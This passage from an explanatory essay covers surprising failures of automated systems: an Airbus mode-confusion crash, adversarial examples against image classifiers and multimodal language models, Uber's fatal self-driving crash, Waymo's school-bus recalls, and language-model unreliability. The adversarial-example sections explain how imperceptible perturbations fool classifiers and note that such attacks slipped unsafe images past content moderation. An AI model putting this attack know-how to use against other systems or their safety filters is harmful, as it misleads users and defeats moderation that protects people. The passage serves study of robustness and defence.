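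Flight 148 supports Norman's argument in several respects. Airbus expected pilots to check whatever they set on the control panel against the main flight display. That display showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected descent angle or rate, so the crew could not make the most important check there. The pointer for the actual rate of descent stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, so pilots had to read any faster rate from two digits.

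Yet some feedback was available. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission calculated that the descent rate should have been displayed in amber for the last 40 seconds. The altimeter reading was also falling fast, and the captain had seen the rising speed. Norman could reply that information on a screen is not useful feedback unless it draws a busy person's attention. The commission itself questioned whether amber was urgent enough, but it attributed the missed warning less to the display itself than to its being new to these pilots. It also thought a better display could sharply reduce how much experience pilots needed to notice such a warning.

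The two explanations overlap, because the worse the display is, the more pilots need to know to work out what the automation is doing. Sarter and Woods found both weak feedback and faulty mental models behind the surprises they collected. Neither explanation fully accounts for Flight 148, where the pilots also left out the height checks that should have revealed the error. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the inquiry found a serious lack of communication between the pilots.

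### Changes after the accident

Airbus changed the control panel to show a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for "-3.3". According to the FAA's description of the A320, the main flight display also shows the selected rate or angle, so Airbus seems to have filled that gap as well. These changes remove a clear source of confusion, but the FAA gives no count of mode errors before and after them, so it is unknown how many errors they have prevented.

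The evidence on training is weaker still. The commission recommended changes to crew training and to the way airlines pair pilots. Sarter and Woods observed courses that taught recipes for single tasks. They wanted airlines to teach how the modes fit together, and to continue the training after pilots had begun flying passengers. These proposals follow from the gaps they found, but their studies did not test whether pilots trained this way would be surprised less often.

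There is better evidence for a device that Flight 148 lacked, a *ground proximity warning system*, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The airline had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not started installing it.

In the five years before the United States required this alarm in 1975, American airlines averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. From 1979 on, the FAA counts only three, one in 1985 and two in 1989. American controllers also adapted their procedures to the new equipment, so the alarm may not account for the whole decline. But between 1983 and April 1991, crews who had heard the alarm filed 64 reports with a confidential American reporting scheme, and in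 at least 35 of them the crew said it had prevented an accident. The alarm can get a crew to climb before they have worked out what the autopilot is doing or why.

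## Image classifiers and changes people cannot see

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the colour values of a picture and produces a label, such as "panda", with a level of confidence. Engineers cannot trace its surprising behaviour to rules that people wrote, as they can with an autopilot. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that, by the end of the 2010s, classifiers matched adults at naming the objects in ordinary photographs.

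A change too small for anyone to see can make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*, because someone designs the change to cause the error. Adversarial examples are the strongest evidence that classifiers can fail in incomprehensible ways, since users cannot see the cause even when they look for it.

### The first adversarial examples

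In early experiments, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched by computer for a very small change that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the changes were hard to see, but AlexNet, an influential classifier, labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

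When researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51 per cent right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left the digits easy to read, but the networks they were designed for got every one wrong. A user who judged difficulty by eye would have expected more mistakes on the noisy digits.

Changes that fooled one network often fooled another. The team trained two networks on separate halves of a collection of digits, designed changes to fool the first and enlarged them slightly. The second network then misclassified 43 per cent of the altered digits, compared with 2.7 per cent when the team added random noise of the same size.

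The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed its colour values by 0.007 on the scale used by the classifier GoogLeNet, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon. A pilot puzzled by a mode change can look for the mode label on a display, but someone comparing the two panda pictures would see no difference that explains the new answer.

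### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple sum. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "gibbon" and a negative one means "panda". An attacker who may change each input by at most a small amount *e* can raise the score most by adding *e* wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is *e* times the sum of the absolute weights:

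shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × average absolute weight × n

A colour picture 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and *e* is 0.007, each input shifts the score by only 0.00007 on average, but together they shift it by 0.00007 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, that shift could raise the score from −5 to 5.5 and the probability of "gibbon" from 0.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

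Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, the typical shift in the score is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.027. The worst-case shift is nearly 400 times as large. This helps explain why a network can withstand heavy random noise but fail after a faint, deliberate change.

The sum also shows that even a simple classifier can fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Adversarial changes to the images raised the error rate to 99 per cent. These changes were much larger than those made to the panda image, but people could still read the digits easily.

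Although deep networks are not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough, at least near a given image, for the same explanation to hold. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the networks behaved less linearly between an ordinary image and its adversarial version than in random directions. The sum therefore shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain what happens in a deep network.

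### Patterns that do predict the label

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a façade, because it works on natural images but fails on others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that classifiers learn real patterns in the images that people do not perceive.

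"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if multiplying it by the correct label gives a positive number on average. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst small change allowed to each image. A *non-robust* feature is useful on ordinary images, but small changes can make it point to the wrong class. Standard training aims only at correct labels, so the network learns to use both kinds.

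To test whether non-robust features really predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled:

1. They took an ordinary image, for example of a dog, and chose a different class as its target, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image very slightly, so that an existing classifier labelled it "cat". People still saw a dog.
3. They saved the altered image with the label "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
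4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all the dog images might be labeled "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images.

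| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed targets are the harder test. With random targets, visible features may have given the classifier a little information about the labels, but with fixed targets they would have lowered its score, because a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call an ordinary dog a cat. The classifier could label ordinary images correctly only by using the faint patterns that the alterations had added, and these were good enough to identify real cats.

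On this account, an adversarial change reverses patterns that normally predict the label, so the classifier, which relies on those patterns, gives the wrong answer. The failure fits how the classifier normally works and seems irregular only to people, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of their results, suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse to detect such patterns, or that people may be unable to grasp features scattered across a whole image.

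Winograd and Flores expected failures where a program lacked background that its users had, but here the classifier uses information that its users lack. Users still cannot tell where it will make errors. The human labels make this worse, since anyone who reads "panda" is likely to assume that the classifier relied on the black and white fur.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote that researchers still had no consensus on the basic mechanism. They proposed *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Because the features overlap, an attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the interference adds up.

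Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 internal units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attack reduced the superposition. They could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, using an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the two theories by proposing that a network trained to resist attack drops its non-robust features and so has fewer features to represent.

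Specialists can therefore calculate a change that will make a network fail, but they still disagree about why networks are so vulnerable to such changes. Nobody can yet explain the misclassified panda as fully as Suchman could explain the copier's repeated instruction.

### Current models and the cost of defence

Many current vision systems are language models that also accept images, and they remain vulnerable to altered images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene they had chosen, without access to the models' internal workings. The attack succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, with rates of 77.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, 81.6 per cent for Claude 4.6 and 80.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models.

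*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also includes an altered panda picture, which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog. This is a selected example, so it gives no failure rate. Nie and colleagues do give rates. They also report that their changes are harder to see than those of earlier methods, but this doesn't mean that nobody could see them.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers add altered images with correct labels to the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one digit classifier's error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When the defended classifier made mistakes, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

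On photographs, the defence is less effective and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers published up to 2024 with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6 per cent accurate on ordinary images and 75.28 per cent accurate under a standard attack, while the best undefended model was 99.5 per cent accurate on ordinary images. The 30 defended ImageNet models averaged 46.7 per cent under attack and 73.1 per cent on ordinary images, the latter an average of 8.5 points lower than undefended networks of the same design. Ilyas and colleagues' theory would predict some loss of accuracy on ordinary images, because the defence discourages a network from using patterns that help classify them.

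Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation for large models. *T-VSS* (2026), which proposes an alternative defence, notes that existing methods for models that handle both images and text typically need labelled data and computationally intensive retraining.

### Guessing the machine's answer

The main evidence that people can make sense of adversarial images comes from Zhou and Firestone, two psychologists at Johns Hopkins University. In seven of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess the label a machine had given to an image. They told participants that the machine sometimes gave surprising answers and that these images had caused some of those answers.

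The first experiment used 48 odd-looking patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 185. For each pattern, participants chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They chose AlexNet's label more often than the alternative for 45 of the 48 patterns.

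Later experiments made the task harder by asking participants to choose between the machine's top two labels for a pattern, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", or from all 48 labels at once. Other experiments used images resembling television static, digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, or computer models of objects with misleading surface textures. In every experiment, most participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

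Zhou and Firestone suggest that the machine's answers seem strange partly because it must always choose a label from its list. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but the classifier cannot make that distinction. It fits the idea of a limited imitation because it can name objects as a person does but must name one even when none is there.

### The reply from Bristol

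Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported how many participants matched the machine's labels more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would pass by this method. They therefore measured the average percentage of images on which people and the machine agreed.

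| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Answer "What is this?" from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static-like images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Identify the machine's reading of an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
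| Photograph with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Object with a misleading texture, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Each of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on fewer than half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

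Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. In the first of their new experiments, they showed participants ten of the original patterns with four possible labels for each. The classifier had labelled one pattern, which contained a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence. When the other three labels were random, people agreed with the classifier on 49.8 per cent of the patterns. When the alternatives also suited the pattern (for the orange curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"), agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

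The choice of image mattered just as much. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the patterns with others that the classifier labelled just as confidently but people had rated the least typical of each label. People's agreement with the classifier fell below chance. For a new set of static-like images, agreement was exactly at chance, and people did not beat chance on any of them.

The reply shows that the original results depended heavily on which images and labels people saw. Some agreement remained, since people could make sense of some patterns. A user would also have an advantage over these participants when the machine fails, because its wrong label would already be on the screen. Someone who sees "bagel" under a golden blob may understand the mistake even if they could not have predicted it.

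Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the invisibly altered panda, even with a choice of labels. They thought we could learn little from such images about how people and machines recognise objects, because the limits of human eyesight might be enough to explain why their answers differ. That may be right as psychology, but it does not help users explain a failure whose cause they cannot see.

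They also argued that invisible changes were less of a practical threat, because these were the least likely to fool other systems and often stopped working if someone rotated or resized the picture. Nie and colleagues' success with ten commercial models weakens the first reason, but it does not show whether such changes would still work after, for example, a car's camera photographs the picture.

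### Failures that nobody searched for

Adversarial examples seem to lie close to almost every image, but Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they are so improbable that ordinary test sets rarely or never contain one. An attacker has to search for them. The 1986 claim is mainly about failures that people meet while using a system, without an attacker's help. The panda example shows that a classifier can fail in a way no user could foresee or explain, but it is not evidence that users often meet such failures.

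Attackers can still show these images to users. Nie and colleagues got unsafe pictures past automated content moderation, and a human moderator who later found one would see nothing in it that explained why the system had allowed it.

Failures without an attacker are often easier to investigate. Dujmović and colleagues cite studies in which a change of colour or pose caused a wrong label. People can see such changes but do not expect them to matter, much as they do not expect a language model to fail when someone rewords a question. Dujmović and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers added a pixel to each picture that indicated its class, and networks learned to classify the pictures by that pixel alone. These failures are irregular too, but a user who compared enough examples might find the pattern.

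*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural variation of this kind, in tasks that included classifying images and answering questions about them. It found recurring patterns of failure. Targeted training or changes to the network could make the models more robust, though often with drawbacks elsewhere. Designers can warn users about recurring patterns, which they cannot do for changes that people cannot see. But the study measured the models' errors without observing people who relied on them, so it cannot show whether users would notice the patterns themselves.

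## The 2018 driverless-car death in Tempe

A self-driving car also uses software to label what its sensors detect, and other software steers and brakes according to those labels. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the car never braked for her.

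The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the main account of the crash. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and a *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

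### The last six seconds

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where the object would go.

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
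| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

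The car slowed slightly before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had labelled a stationary object. Herzberg was walking to the right, so the car would have steered the way she was going. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was too late for that manoeuvre, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

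The records point to four distinct ways the system could fail, each with its own cause and effect. Uber's designers could have foreseen all four, some more easily than others.

### No expectation that she would cross

The software predicted an object's path from a *goal* typical of its class and from its *tracking history*, the places where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only from their tracking history, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

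So the software had a category for pedestrians but was not designed to account for one crossing in the middle of a block. Uber knew that people did this. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median strip had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

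### Losing her movements

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

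A driver who cannot tell whether a shape ahead is a car or a bicycle can still see that it is moving across the road. Uber's software could use that movement only while its label for the object stayed the same.

This failure mode was harder to notice by watching the car drive, because the rule does little harm when labels are stable. But designers could have found it on paper by asking what would happen to an object whose label kept changing. Someone pushing a bicycle is an obvious example, since they have features of two classes. Engineers ask this kind of question about each part of a design in failure mode analysis.

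Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. Uber reported that the new version, run on the sensor data from the crash, recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled other unusual road users.

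### A second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then began a one-second period that Uber called *action suppression*, during which the car held off braking while the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this period began.

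If the danger remained after that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The car travelled about 61 feet during the one-second suppression, which began about 73 feet from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. If the car had started braking at once, within its own limits, it would have reached the point of impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph, because one of those limits made the braking build up slowly. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With immediate braking, the higher limit would have cut the speed to a little over 20 mph.

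The Volvo also had emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off when the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. Braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

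Uber's designers had chosen the delay themselves, so they did not have to predict this failure mode. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Sudden braking has its own dangers, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to unnecessary braking. Both the delay and the rule against braking to soften an impact depended on an alert operator. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for combining it with that rule.

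### The person behind the wheel

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

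Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely need them. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber also had evidence from its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, videos from the cameras facing its operators showed that 18 had broken its rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it rarely reviewed these videos, and there is no sign that it had ever checked this operator's. In autumn 2017, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. After the crash, it went back to two and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

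### What the logs explain

The car's behaviour looks bizarre from outside. It detected an object in the road, tracked it for about four seconds and then planned to steer in the direction the object was moving. Almost all of this can be explained from the logs, because people had written the rules for goals, history and emergency braking.

The NTSB says that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But it also says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, so it remains unclear why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The image classifiers' wrong labels are similarly hard to explain.

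The failure was irregular given the earlier record of Uber's cars. An Uber car had been the one to hit something in only two of the 37 earlier incidents. One hit a bent post in a cycle lane, and the other hit a parked car after its operator had taken the wheel to avoid oncoming traffic. Nothing in that record would have led an operator to expect that the car might not brake for a person in the road.

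The crash is much weaker evidence about whether users find such failures incomprehensible. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the operator had no time to be puzzled by the failure. It is also unclear how much the car's imitation of human driving contributed to her inattention. People who see a car overtake and stop at red lights may expect it to stop for a pedestrian too, but many trips without trouble could make someone just as complacent about a machine that did not imitate humans.

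### Setting limits on where a car drives

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. In Tempe, Uber limited its cars to routes it had mapped, on urban and rural roads but not highways, at up to 45 mph. They could drive by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the route limit by not starting anywhere else, while operators were responsible for judging the weather.

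The crash happened within all of these limits, and the car had reported no sensor or system failures. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Designers can exclude highways or snowstorms from an operational design domain, but they cannot control what people do on the roads that remain. Arizona law prohibited Herzberg from crossing where she did, but people cross there anyway.

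Limiting where and how fast a car drives can still make such events less dangerous. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove at no more than 25 mph. At the hardest braking Uber's system allowed in Tempe, a car needs about 95 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 29 feet from 25 mph, not counting the distance it travels while the system reacts and the braking builds up.

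Conditions can also change during a journey, so a car has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain and respond safely. In May 2026, Waymo, which runs cars with nobody behind the wheel, filed a recall about flooded roads. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable.

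A month later, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Other recalls concern things that no practical domain could exclude, such as roadway barriers. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles.

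### Driverless cars and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

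Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall in December.

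An update had introduced Waymo's failure, which made it irregular in a way that Uber's was not. Someone who had watched Waymo's cars wait correctly for school buses all summer would have had good reason to expect the same in September. Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks, but people at the roadside could not have known that the car was moving to clear the bus's path.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. By the following month, its cars had received at least four more violations, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

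At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a message to an employee in Michigan asking, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. These are preliminary NTSB findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The employee made this mistake on a single question, not during a long, dull watch like the Tempe operator's. The incident would have looked much like the earlier ones to someone at the roadside, but repairing the software's driving rules would not prevent a remote employee's mistake.

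The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to the regulator's filing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the repair failed, and NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents.

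### Comparisons with human drivers

A driverless car can fail in strange ways and still crash less often than a human driver. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report in December 2025 that the company's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (about 92 per cent fewer). But this is the company's own figure, and the comparison depends on whether the human drivers used similar roads and how many minor crashes they failed to report.

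In a crash the following month, a Waymo car faced a hazard similar to the one in Tempe. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California (NHTSA, 2026). The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Uber's car had much longer to respond to Herzberg and did not brake at all. The lower speed in Santa Monica probably helped too, so it is unclear from these crashes how much of the difference was due to better software.

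An overall crash rate is also weak evidence of how cars behave around school buses. Peña told CBS News that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around them than human drivers, and mentioned that Austin drivers had once committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident there. Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin in about half a school year. That is far fewer, but Waymo's cars are also a small share of the city's traffic. At that pace, they would match the old human rate if they accounted for about one in 200 of all encounters with Austin's school buses. If their share was smaller, they were doing worse than people. Waymo's statement did not include the number of encounters in Austin, which is needed to calculate that share.

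## Language models that fail at easy questions

Language models are an obvious case of limited imitation, since they answer in fluent sentences like a well-read person. They are also the best systems so far for measuring whether failures are irregular. Unlike outsiders judging Waymo's cars, researchers testing a language model choose the questions, so they know exactly how many it got right. They can also ask people how hard each question looks.

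### Thirty-two models and five kinds of task

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The GPT models ranged from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Some of the 32 were *raw* models, trained only to predict text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, in many cases using people's ratings of the models' answers.

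All the models did the same five kinds of task. The last column of the table gives human estimates of the percentage of ordinary people who would fail at the example.

| Task | Example | Measure of difficulty | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24,427 and 7,120 | Number of carries | 35% |
| Anagrams | Make a word from "ngiotuq" (quoting) | Number of letters | 50% |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | How little known the city is | 93% |
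| Science | Say what shining a light through a diamond can do, from four options | People's ratings | 37% |
| Rearranging information | Shorten the keynote talks in an agenda and move everything else forward | Length of the text and amount of change | 55% |

To get these percentages, Zhou and colleagues asked people recruited online, mostly non-experts, how hard they expected questions to be. For each kind of task, they then picked the measure that best matched the answers and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. For science, they used existing human difficulty ratings.

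The researchers put every question to the models in 15 different wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*. An avoidant answer might be a refusal, a change of subject or text that did not answer anything.

On almost every task, models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people, so a user's sense of difficulty is a rough guide to where a model will fail. But the models were also unreliable on easy questions. No LLaMA model got even 60 per cent right at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty.

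A model with an ideal error boundary would get everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Users could then learn that level and stay below it. Zhou and colleagues scored each model on how closely it fitted this pattern. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than raw models but fitted the pattern less well.

Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people some reason to start relying on them. A user who did might still get a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and then the right one to "3913 + 92 =". The newer models were generally less sensitive to wording than the raw ones, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

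Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers' aims may explain the pattern. Developers want high scores on standard tests, and a model can score higher by solving more hard problems even if it still gets some easy ones wrong. Developers may also have been training models on more difficult and sophisticated text.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

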